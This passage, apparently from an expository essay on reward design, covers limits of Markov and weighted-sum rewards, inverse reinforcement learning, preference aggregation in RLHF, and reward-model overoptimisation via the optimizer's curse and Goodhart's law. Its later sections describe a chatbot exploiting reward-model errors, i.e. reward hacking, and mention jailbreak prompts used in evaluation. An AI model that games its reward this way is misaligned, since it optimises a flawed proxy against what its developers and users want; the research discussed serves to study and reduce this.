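Each line contains all four numbers, so the two acceptable policies have the same combined return as the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. For example, if the engineer gives 1 for a red front door, 1 for a blue back door and 0 otherwise, painting the front door red and the back door blue scores 2. Painting the front door blue and the back door red is equally acceptable but scores 0, which is less than the 1 for painting both doors red.

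The task violates the fifth axiom because a blue back door is better after a red front door and worse after a blue one. The engineer can solve this by adding the colour of the front door to the robot's state and rewarding a back door that differs from it. But with ten doors whose colours all matter, the state has to distinguish 1,024 combinations. Abel and Ho (2026) emphasise in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that Markov rewards are convenient because an algorithm can calculate the value of a state from the next reward and the value of the next state, without knowing how the system got there.

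Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They repeatedly drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, usually with four states and three actions, and checked whether any Markov reward would make exactly those policies best. In nearly every setting, no such reward existed for some of the sets, and this happened more often as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. But random sets of policies may not resemble anything people want, so engineers can't infer from these results how often they will meet the problem.

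A task with only one acceptable policy is much easier to express as a reward, because an engineer can give 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for every other action. But an engineer who can already write down the right action for every state has little need for a system that learns. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, add that learning rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly. They use this standard for their own results.

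### Weights that never choose the middle

Skalse and Abate consider systems with several rewards, one for each objective, and a rule that ranks policies by their expected return on each reward. They prove that a single Markov reward can replace them only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. The result extends Harsanyi's theorem, with objectives in place of people.

Suppose a company is choosing between three policies for an AI assistant and scores every answer for helpfulness and safety. An obliging policy answers every request in full and scores (10, 0). A refusing policy scores (0, 10). A careful policy leaves out dangerous details and scores (4, 4). If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

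- Obliging: 10w
- Refusing: 10(1 − w)
- Careful: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

For any w, either the obliging or the refusing policy scores at least 5, so the careful policy never scores highest. Yet someone who needs some helpfulness and some safety in every answer would choose the careful policy. If it improved to (6, 6), it would score highest under equal weights.

The careful policy is on the *Pareto front*, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without loss on another. But on a graph of the three policies, it lies below the straight line between the obliging policy and the refusing one, where the front bends inwards. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough*, their reply to Silver and his co-authors, that no linear weighting of the objectives gives the highest score to an option below such a line.

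A defender of weights can reply that the company should toss a coin before each answer, following the obliging policy on heads and the refusing policy on tails. This averages (5, 5), which beats the careful policy's (4, 4) on both objectives, so choosing by weights correctly excludes the careful policy.

The reply works if only long-run averages matter. A factory that must limit its total emissions for the year, for example, can make up for a dirty day with a clean one. But the reply fails if each occasion has to be adequate by itself. Half the assistant's users would get dangerous answers and the other half would get refusals. The coin also doesn't help with a decision that the company makes only once.

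| Rule for scoring a policy | Obliging | Refusing | Careful | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| The smaller of its two average scores | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| The average of each answer's smaller score | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The company can get the careful policy by using the last rule as its reward, so that each answer earns the smaller of its two scores. This reward is a single number but not a weighted sum. It doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, which covers only rules that depend on a policy's averages.

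For longer tasks, the company has to total each score over the whole task before taking the smaller one. Suppose a conversation contains two answers, scoring (10, 0) and (0, 10). Taking the smaller score from each answer and adding them gives 0, but both scores total 10 over the conversation, so the smaller total is 10. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, therefore apply a non-linear rule to accumulated returns and not to the reward at each step. The engineer must then either give a reward only at the end of the conversation or add the running totals to the state.

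Sometimes a designer wants a random policy. Suppose the company wants as much helpfulness as it can get while keeping *average* safety at 3 or more. Its best choice is to follow the obliging policy seven times in ten and the refusing policy three times in ten, which gives an average of 7 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) explains that a goal with a constraint may have only a random policy as its best solution, whereas a scalar reward always has a best policy that isn't random. The expected return of a mixture is the weighted average of its parts' returns, so it can't exceed the return of the better part. Diamond had made the same objection to Harsanyi's observer, who could see no advantage in tossing a fair coin.

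### Caution and keeping a way back

A designer may also want a system to avoid risk. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing the other half. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5, but many people would prefer the reliable policy.

The standard remedy in economics is to score each policy by a function of the total that rises ever more slowly, such as its square root. The reliable policy then scores √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble 0.5 × √11 ≈ 1.66. In a single choice, the engineer can replace the payoffs with their square roots. Over many steps this fails, because the square root of a sum is not the sum of the square roots. The value of another unit depends on how many the system has already collected, and a Markov reward can't reflect this unless the state includes the total so far.

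Skalse and Abate prove a general version for discount factors of at least 0.5, which includes nearly all those in use. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, their returns can differ only in zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. An engineer therefore can't make a system more cautious by switching to another Markov reward that ranks histories the same way. In a particular environment, many histories may be impossible, and a suitable reward may then exist. But the engineer would need to know the environment in detail to construct it, and it might not have the same effect elsewhere.

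They find a similar problem with the instruction that a robot should always be *able* to return to its starting point. In a familiar building, an engineer could list the rooms with no way back and penalise the robot for entering them, but no fixed list works in every building. Engineers often use reinforcement learning so that a system can cope with places they don't know, and much of that benefit is lost if they need a complete map to write the reward.

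### Whether a combination is again one number

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues conclude more broadly from these limits that systems should receive a list of rewards and learn about each one separately. Silver and his co-authors had called scalar reward the general problem and several objectives a special case. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar is a list with one entry, so a method for lists also covers scalars.

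They also point to animals, which seek food, water, warmth and company and avoid pain. Even if the brain compares these on a single scale, they argue, the weights depend on how hungry or thirsty the animal is. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because hunger can be part of the animal's state, and a single reward can then give food a high value in hungry states and a low one in others. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* concedes this but still rejects the reward hypothesis.

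A stronger reply is that a system with a list of rewards must still choose, and any consistent way of choosing amounts to maximising a single number. If its preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, it acts as if it were maximising the average of some utility. According to *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main methods for handling several rewards optimise a scalar built from them. One such scalar, the generalised Gini function, sorts the scores and gives the lowest the most weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the obliging and refusing policies both score 2 and the careful policy scores 4.

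The reply is correct about systems that satisfy the axioms, but "a single number" can mean a number for each policy, each history or each step. Scoring each policy by the smaller of its two averages gives every policy a number, but it violates independence, because the obliging and refusing policies each score 0 while a coin toss between them scores 5. No reward, even one that depends on the whole history, has an expected return that ranks policies this way.

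Some people also reject the axioms for their goal. They may give safety strict priority, or leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, as the woman does with law and the clarinet. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis cannot encode goals that involve incomparability or incommensurability.

A list of rewards can express more goals than a single reward can. The engineer with the two doors could score red and blue separately and require at least 1 on each, and only the acceptable policies would pass. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of non-random policies, some list of rewards can characterise it. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra expressiveness means violating at least one of their axioms. This objection is serious only to people who think every reasonable goal must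 satisfy the axioms, and the painter's ordinary goal violates the fifth.

### What separate scores still gain

Even a company whose preferences can be represented by a single number has practical reasons to keep separate scores. With equal weights, a total of 5 could come from the obliging policy, the refusing policy or a coin toss between them. Someone who sees only the total can't tell whether the assistant is useless, dangerous or sometimes one and sometimes the other. With separate scores, the company can set a minimum for safety and see that the obliging policy fails it.

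Separate scores also make mistakes in the weights easier to correct. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to balance travel time, energy use and the risk of harm. Its engineers are probably not ethicists or lawyers, and other people will bear the consequences of the trade-off they choose. In *multi-policy* learning, the system learns a set of policies suited to different trade-offs, and the people responsible choose among them later. If they change their minds, they can switch to another policy without retraining the system, as they would have to if it had learned only from the weighted total.

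A system that scores its objectives separately could also detect a trade-off that nobody has considered. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could refer the decision to a person or shut down safely, or, if there was no time for either, act and report the decision for review. A separate score for animal safety would not be enough for this, because the system would also need some measure of its own uncertainty.

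However, Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only with a small number of objectives. Most research considers two to four, but one psychological theory they discuss lists ten basic human values. Someone still has to choose the thresholds and the policy, and each separate score can be as inaccurate as a total.

### How language-model training combines objectives

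Developers of large language models adjust them after their initial training to make them more helpful, honest and safe. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, gives the standard objective as the average over prompts and responses of

reward − β × log(P(response) / P₀(response))

Here P is the probability that the model now gives the response, and P₀ is the probability that a reference model would give it. The second term penalises the model for drifting from the reference, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.5 and a response is four times as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty is 0.5 × log 4 ≈ 0.69, so a reward of 3 counts as 2.31.

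The reward often has to combine several qualities. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the prevailing approach as a weighted sum, the rule that can never choose the careful policy. The paper warns that a high score on one quality can hide a serious violation of another. With equal weights, the obliging policy beats the careful one by 5 to 4 even though it scores zero for safety.

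Some training methods, such as *direct preference optimisation*, never calculate a sum. Song explains that the model learns directly from pairs of responses in which one is marked as preferred. But someone who prefers a helpful, slightly risky response to a safe, useless one has already traded helpfulness against safety, and the pair alone doesn't show how they weighed the two.

Researchers have also developed methods that keep the objectives separate until a later stage. Vamplew and colleagues describe a method by Wu and others that trains separate reward models for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness, then combines their scores. This makes the trade-off visible to the developer, but the combination is still linear. Another method, by Rame and others, trains a separate copy of a language model for each objective and blends the copies' parameters to match a chosen trade-off, so a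 user can ask for a different balance without any new training.

Bao and colleagues want developers to treat some requirements as thresholds or strict priorities and to report trade-offs openly. To show what current evaluations miss, they wrote 91 prompts in which objectives conflict, people legitimately disagree or essential information is missing. For example, a cybersecurity expert asks for code to analyse vulnerabilities without saying whether he has permission to test the system. Only 13.7 per cent of the 364 responses from four language models identified the difficulty and handled it appropriately. Including partial successes, the figure was 27.2 per cent.

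Bao and colleagues chose the prompts to expose these failures and present the test as a demonstration, so the percentages don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. They also don't show that weighted sums caused the failures, because the test didn't compare models trained with a single reward to otherwise similar models trained with separate rewards.

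## Learning the weights from human choices

Someone has to supply the weights in a weighted sum. A driver constantly trades speed against safety and comfort, but she could hardly say how many seconds a smoother bend is worth. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) gives driving as an example of a task where engineers may find such trade-offs difficult to write down. A robot's reward isn't trivial to specify even for the much simpler task of inserting a peg using camera images (Gleave and Toyer, 2022).

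Engineers therefore often learn the weights from what people do, or from which of two results people prefer. Either way, the engineers must assume something about how people's choices relate to what they want, which is what Socrates and the many disagreed about.

### Working backwards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward that the behaviour maximises, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behaviour that maximises a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they assumed that the observed person acts optimally.

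Suppose a driver takes a route that is 10 minutes longer but avoids 4 difficult junctions. If she chose optimally, avoiding a junction is worth at least 2.5 minutes to her. Another day she refuses a 20-minute detour around 4 similar junctions, so avoiding one is worth at most 5 minutes. Any figure between 2.5 and 5 fits both choices. A reward that is the same whatever she does also fits, because it makes every choice equally good.

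Ng and Russell dealt with this ambiguity by picking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives most clearly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) finds the same ambiguity when the people observed do not act optimally, and suggests picking the reward that best separates their behaviour from a baseline known to be much worse. Both rules exclude the constant reward, but the reward they select may still not be the driver's own.

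The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Abbeel and Ng showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If those features are travel time and number of junctions, a car that matches the driver's average on both gets the same average reward as she does, whatever the weights are.

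Matching her choices is less useful when the car faces a new one. Every figure between 2.5 and 5 supports an 8-minute detour around 4 junctions, but only some support a 15-minute one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that, in general, how much ambiguity an engineer can tolerate depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains that data from more tasks can narrow the range.

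### What a person wants and how she errs

More data helps much less if the driver makes systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward and a *planner*. The reward represents what she wants, and the planner, which includes her biases and lapses, turns it into behaviour. Even an observer who could predict everything she will do couldn't work out the pair, because for any reward, some planner would produce exactly the same behaviour.

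Suppose the drinker goes out every Friday. At least four explanations fit:

- She wants to go out and chooses perfectly.
- She wants to stay at home and always chooses the worst option.
- She wants nothing, and going out on Fridays is simply what she does.
- She wants a clear head on Saturday but gives in to temptation.

Economists who infer her utilities from her choices assume the first explanation, but her complaints on Saturday morning probably fit the last one better.

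Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the pair. A program for the fourth explanation can be used to compute her behaviour, and a few more lines turn that behaviour into any of the first three. The same is true of whichever explanation is shortest, so the first three are never much longer than the shortest. The fourth also has a mirror image, in which she wants the opposite and errs in the opposite direction, and its program needs little more than two extra minus signs.

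They don't prove that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, but they give reasons to expect it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human error would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since anyone can design a language in which a chosen explanation is one character long.

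An observer who has no idea what a person wants also can't protect her by acting cautiously. Suppose one of two options is worth 1 to her and the other 0. Picking either one risks a regret of 1, and tossing a coin has an expected regret of 0.5 whichever option is better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, without information about the reward, every policy risks at least half of the worst possible regret.

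They conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that he can't get these from observation alone. People often agree about one another's motives and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest one candidate, *resource rationality*, which treats people's errors as the result of sensibly using limited time and attention. This should count against the second explanation, because someone who reliably finds the worst option has done all the thinking needed to find the best. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply. Even if resource rationality works, it doesn't refute them, because it is a normative assumption of the kind they ask for. The drinker's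 behaviour doesn't show that she goes out because she had too little time to think.

### Preferences of people who give in

A more specific assumption is that people discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, so their preferences can reverse as a reward gets closer. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built this assumption into a program that infers preferences. In their example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. An identical shop was slightly nearer to where she set out, so she could have gone there if she had wanted a donut from the start. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop.

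In their model, each place gives one payoff on arrival and another a step later. Suppose a donut brings Alice 10 units of pleasure and then 6 of discomfort, while the café brings 4 units of pleasure and then 8 more. If she divides each payoff by 1 plus the number of steps until it arrives, her values are:

- At the start, with the shop 5 steps away and the café 7: donut 10/6 − 6/7 ≈ 0.8, café 4/8 + 8/9 ≈ 1.4
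- At the shop door, with the café 2 steps away: donut 10 − 6/2 = 7, café 4/3 + 8/4 ≈ 3.3

Evans and colleagues then gave their program three walks by one person, who ate donuts twice and reached the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that this person prefers donuts and has to treat the café visit as random error. A restaurant recommender using that model would keep sending the person to the donut shop, even if they wanted to avoid donuts. Evans and colleagues' program also allowed for temptation, and gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café.

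Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent chose the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is compatible with an even split and shows only that people don't simply count visits. People also rely on background knowledge. A group of 120 people who had already seen walks suggesting a preference for the café rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of what Alice and Beth did. People who hadn't seen those walks more often suggested that the walker didn't know which places were open or liked one donut shop better.

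The program also rests on a value judgment, that Alice's undiscounted payoffs are her real preferences and her impatience is a bias. But if Alice cares less about later discomfort, the donut may be what she wants. Evans and colleagues mention a daily smoker who wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. His regret is a good reason to treat smoking as a lapse, but an observer who only counted his cigarettes would not know about it.

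Knowing the general form of the bias may not be enough either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that the behaviour of such agents generally reveals too little about their reward to identify the best policy for that reward. People who are still learning present a similar problem, since their early choices reflect inexperience as well as taste. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, model learners who improve in specified ways. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the learner's reward and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

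### Scores from comparisons

Developers of language models mostly ask people directly. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, annotators see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. The developer trains a *reward model* to predict these choices by giving each response a score, r, and then uses the score as the reward. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

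Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that A wins 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88 per cent. Working backwards, a 73 per cent preference for A implies a gap of log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. Predictions depend only on the gap, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as 101 and 100.

The formula turns how *often* people choose A into how *much* better A is. Edgeworth similarly built his unit of pleasure from the smallest difference a person can notice. But a difference that everyone notices need not be important. Nearly all annotators might prefer a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, which would give it a much higher score even though the mistake harms nobody.

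The scores must also be consistent with one another. If A has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen over B, and B has the same chance against C, then A must have an 88 per cent chance against C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that real preferences can instead be circular when different qualities decide different comparisons. An annotator might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity, and C over A for brevity.

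*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that some annotators have no preference until someone asks them, or click without having one. Song reports that people often disagree about complex reasoning and code, and that developers increasingly use language models as judges instead. These models are also biased, including toward longer responses.

### Counting heads instead of stakes

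Suppose 51 per cent of users gain 1 unit if an assistant gives answer A instead of answer B, and the other 49 per cent lose 100. If all annotators choose what is better for them, A wins 51 per cent of the comparisons and scores about 0.04 higher than B. Yet the average change in utility is 0.51 × 1 − 0.49 × 100 ≈ −48.5. If the 49 per cent lost 1,000 instead, the comparisons would be the same.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) traces this problem to *hidden context*, meaning anything that influences annotators' choices but isn't given to the reward model. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly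 helps the majority but badly harms the students who need them.

They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is, in effect, the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. This is not the same as following the majority. Add a third answer, C, and suppose that 51 per cent of users rank the answers A, B, C, while 49 per cent rank them B, C, A:

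| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 51% against B, 51% against C | 51% |
| B | 49% against A, 100% against C | 74.5% |
| C | 49% against A, 0% against B | 24.5% |

B now scores highest, although most users prefer A. The minority escapes harm only because the developer happened to include C. The majority can also make A win by lying. If its members claim to rank C above B, the averages become 51 per cent for A, 49 for B and 50 for C. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) adds that annotators whose choices are partly random can also influence the model by exaggerating how strongly they prefer one response.

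Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The standard method sometimes recovers it, for example when hidden context adds similar random variation to every response. The Pell Grant case is different because one group cares far more about one kind of content.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that if one person's choices follow the formula, enough repeated comparisons would in principle reveal her utilities, because she chooses more consistently when she cares more. But developers usually pool many people's comparisons without recording who made them. Suppose 80 per cent of students prefer other content to grant information by 1 unit, and 20 per cent prefer grant information by 5 units. On average, grant information is better by 0.2 units. But by the formula, the other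 content wins 73.1 per cent of the first group's comparisons and 0.7 per cent of the second's, which is about 59 per cent overall.

Later work shows how general the problem is. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that even with only two types of user, and any continuous formula for how they choose, nobody can learn the ranking of responses by average reward without information about the annotators. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that developers can't even identify which hidden types exist by comparing pairs of responses, and would need rankings of three or more.

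Recording who made each choice helps, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward models for individual annotators or groups. It also notes that annotators differ in how consistently they choose. A careful annotator with a mild preference can therefore look the same as a hasty one with a strong preference. Harsanyi's theorem left a similar gap, because someone still had to decide how to compare one person's units with another's.

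### A range of scores for each response

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that gives each response a distribution of scores. A wide distribution may mean that annotators judged the response by different standards. A developer can then rank responses by a low point in the distribution, so that a response ranks highly only if it scores acceptably by nearly every standard.

They tested this on a public dataset in which annotators had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The models had no information about which standard applied to each pair. The researchers then had the models score pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above the safe one. They also measured how often the models' scores matched annotators' judgments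 about which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

| Training data | Method | Preferred harmful response | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Distribution, ranked by its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

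Using the distribution alone made the model slightly worse than using a single score. The improvement came from ranking responses by the low end of the distribution, which reduced agreement on helpfulness by only 2 points. The researchers tested how the models scored existing responses, not how a chatbot trained on those scores would behave.

The remedy also suits this dataset better than it suits the Pell Grant case. It can detect that students disagree about grant information, but not that the minority has more at stake, because the comparisons don't include that fact. Ranking by the low end might even work against the minority, since most students would rather not see the information.

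### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that better inference would still aim at the wrong thing. They reject the *preferentist* approach, which holds that preferences represent what people value and that AI systems should satisfy them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up their criticism and reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. It finds that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

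Part of the objection is that a preference only ranks one option above another. It doesn't include the reason for the ranking, so it gives little guidance about new cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that the word "preference" can mean a disposition to choose, a liking or an overall judgment. Huckleberry Finn's choice conflicts with his judgment, so a system that watched him would infer that he prefers to protect Jim, but one that asked him what he ought to do would infer that he should turn Jim in. To predict what Huck would endorse on reflection, a system would need to know about his affection for Jim and where his rule about property came from.

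They therefore propose modelling people's decisions in three stages. A person first judges the options on separate values, such as honesty or beauty, then weighs those values against one another where she can, and then decides. The second stage may leave some options unranked, as it does for the woman choosing between law and the clarinet.

People's preferences also change as they adapt to what is available to them, sometimes under oppression or addiction. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that an AI system judged only by whether it satisfies people's expressed preferences could succeed by shaping what they want.

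One reply is to aim at *informed* preferences, the ones people would have if they knew more and thought longer. This works for the drinker who expects a hangover of 3 when it will be 10, since the system can work out what she would choose with the right forecast. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but they think it fails when someone's values change without her learning anything, because neither her earlier nor her later preferences are better informed than the other.

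They also concede that a single learned reward can be adequate for a limited task, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually trade quality against cost or time against comfort. Their objection is strongest against a general assistant that helps someone for years. They would align such an assistant with standards for its role, negotiated by everyone affected.

A defender of preferences can answer that standards come from people too. Someone has to find out what the students, their parents and the company think a good admissions adviser should do, and combine their answers when they disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour agreement over averaging. This should help low-income students, because they could reject an adviser that never mentions grants. But if the company and the students can't agree, someone still has to decide whose objection counts for more.

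## What happens when an imperfect measure is maximised

Any reward model will score some responses too high and others too low. If a company only used the scores to describe its chatbot's responses on average, many of these errors would cancel out. But a chatbot trained to maximise the scores will favour responses that the reward model scores too high. Similarly, people who choose the option with the highest estimate tend to pick one they have overestimated, even when their estimates are right on average.

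### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the drinker has several invitations for Friday, and every one of the evenings would in fact be worth exactly 0 to her. Her forecasts are right on average, but each contains a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit. With a single invitation, she is as likely to be pleasantly surprised as disappointed. With three, she accepts the one that looks best, which is the one with the largest error. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the resulting disappointment, which grows with the number of options:

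| Number of options | Average estimate of the best-looking one | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |

The curse doesn't depend on the bell curve or on the options being equal. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let A be the option that looks best and B the option that is best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's error (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as high as B's. B's error averages zero, because being the best option has nothing to do with the error in its estimate. A's error therefore averages zero or more.

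The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value. If three evenings are worth −1, 0 and 1, the drinker picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, and the evening she picks is worth 0.54 less than its estimate on average. If the evenings are 3 units apart, she picks the best one 98 per cent of the time and the average shortfall is 0.07. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in its simulation, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

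Disappointment differs from *regret*, which is how much less a choice is worth than the best available option. When all the evenings are worth 0, the drinker has no regret whichever she picks. But suppose she could also stay at home and watch a film that she knows is worth 1. With ten invitations, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one looks better than the film, in which case she goes out and loses 1 unit. Fewer invitations would make this mistake less likely.

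### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what the decision maker expected beforehand. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is

m + (estimate − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here m is the average true value of such options, τ is the standard deviation of their true values and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose evenings vary in value with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of 0, and the drinker's errors also have a standard deviation of 1. She should then halve every estimate. On average, the best-looking of ten evenings will have an estimated value of 2.18 and a true value of 1.09, matching the halved estimate. If all evenings are worth 0, τ is 0, every adjusted estimate is 0, and she correctly stays at home with the film.

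Halving every estimate leaves their order unchanged, but adjusting each one for its reliability can change the order. Suppose someone estimates that going to her usual pub is worth 2, with an error of 0.5, and that going to a party given by strangers is worth 3, with an error of 2. The adjusted estimates are 1.6 for the pub and 0.6 for the party, so she should go to the pub.

Ben-Haim points out that it is difficult to know where the prior expectations come from. If the drinker thinks that evenings vary with a standard deviation of 3 when the true figure is 1, she shrinks her estimates by only a tenth and expects 1.96 from an evening that will bring her 1.09. A diary of past evenings would correct this, but a decision without precedent has no such record, and her prior may be as unreliable as the estimates she wants to correct.

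Shrinking her estimates also can't add a consideration, such as friendship, that all of them leave out. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) proposes reducing an AI system's reward where models or annotators disagree. This relies on the reward being most wrong where disagreement is greatest, but a reward model can be confidently wrong.

So far nobody has tried to cause the errors on purpose. If the drinker's friends learn that she chooses parties by the number of drinks on offer, they may put out more drinks and spend less on food and music. The number of drinks was a reasonable guide until she started to choose by it. A measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone makes it a target. This is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. She can no longer use her record of past parties to work out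 how much to shrink her estimates, because it comes from a time when her friends weren't trying to impress her.

### Whether greater accuracy helps

Measuring more accurately doesn't always solve the problem. In 2024 Fluri and colleagues proved that a reward model can have a low average error on its training data and still lead to high regret, which is the gap between the best achievable value and the value obtained. Suppose a chatbot's ordinary responses are worth between 0 and 10, and the reward model scores all of them exactly. One rare kind of response is worth 0, but the reward model gives it 11. If one in 1,000 training examples is of this kind, the average error is only 0.011. A chatbot that maximises the score will give the rare response every time, and its regret will be 10, the worst possible.

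More accuracy would eventually solve this. The rare response can outscore the best ordinary one only if its error exceeds 10, which would add more than 0.01 to the average error, so an average below 0.01 rules this out. But if the rare response made up only one in a million training examples, the average error would have to be below 0.00001. By the theorem, a low enough error guarantees low regret for any given training data that covers every possibility, but for any given level of error, there is some training data that leaves high regret possible. Fluri and colleagues also showed that the problem persists with the usual penalties for drifting from a reference model.

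Training the chatbot also changes which errors matter. The rare response made up one in 1,000 of the responses the developer used to test the reward model, but it is the only response the finished chatbot gives. The reward model's average error would be 11 if the developer tested it again on the chatbot's responses.

Accuracy can also fail to help for a quite different reason. Razin and colleagues found in 2025 that a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher. They measured accuracy by how many pairs of responses a reward model ranks correctly, which takes no account of the size of the gaps. Consider three responses, from best to worst:

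| Reward model | Best | Middle | Worst | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 3 of 3 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2 of 3 |

The first model is perfectly accurate, but a chatbot learns very slowly from it because the algorithm adjusts the chatbot in proportion to differences in reward. The second model gets one pair wrong but gives the best response a much higher reward than the others. Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow whenever a language model's current responses receive similar rewards. The same reward model can therefore train one language model well and another poorly, because the two give different responses.

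Multiplying the first model's scores by 100 would speed up training in this simple case, but the penalty for drifting from the reference model would then count for a hundredth as much relative to the scores. Slow learning also helps if the reward is wrong, because the chatbot takes longer to find the response that scores 11.

### When more optimisation stops helping

In a classic 2022 experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised a language model against imperfect reward models. Asking people to judge every response would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its outputs and optimised the language model against those. As optimisation increased, the score from the smaller models kept rising, but the score from the large one rose at first and then fell. The decline came later when the smaller models had more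 parameters or more training data.

One of their methods was to generate n responses and keep the one with the highest score, which is how the drinker chose between invitations. They found that the large model's score approximately followed

d × (α − βd)

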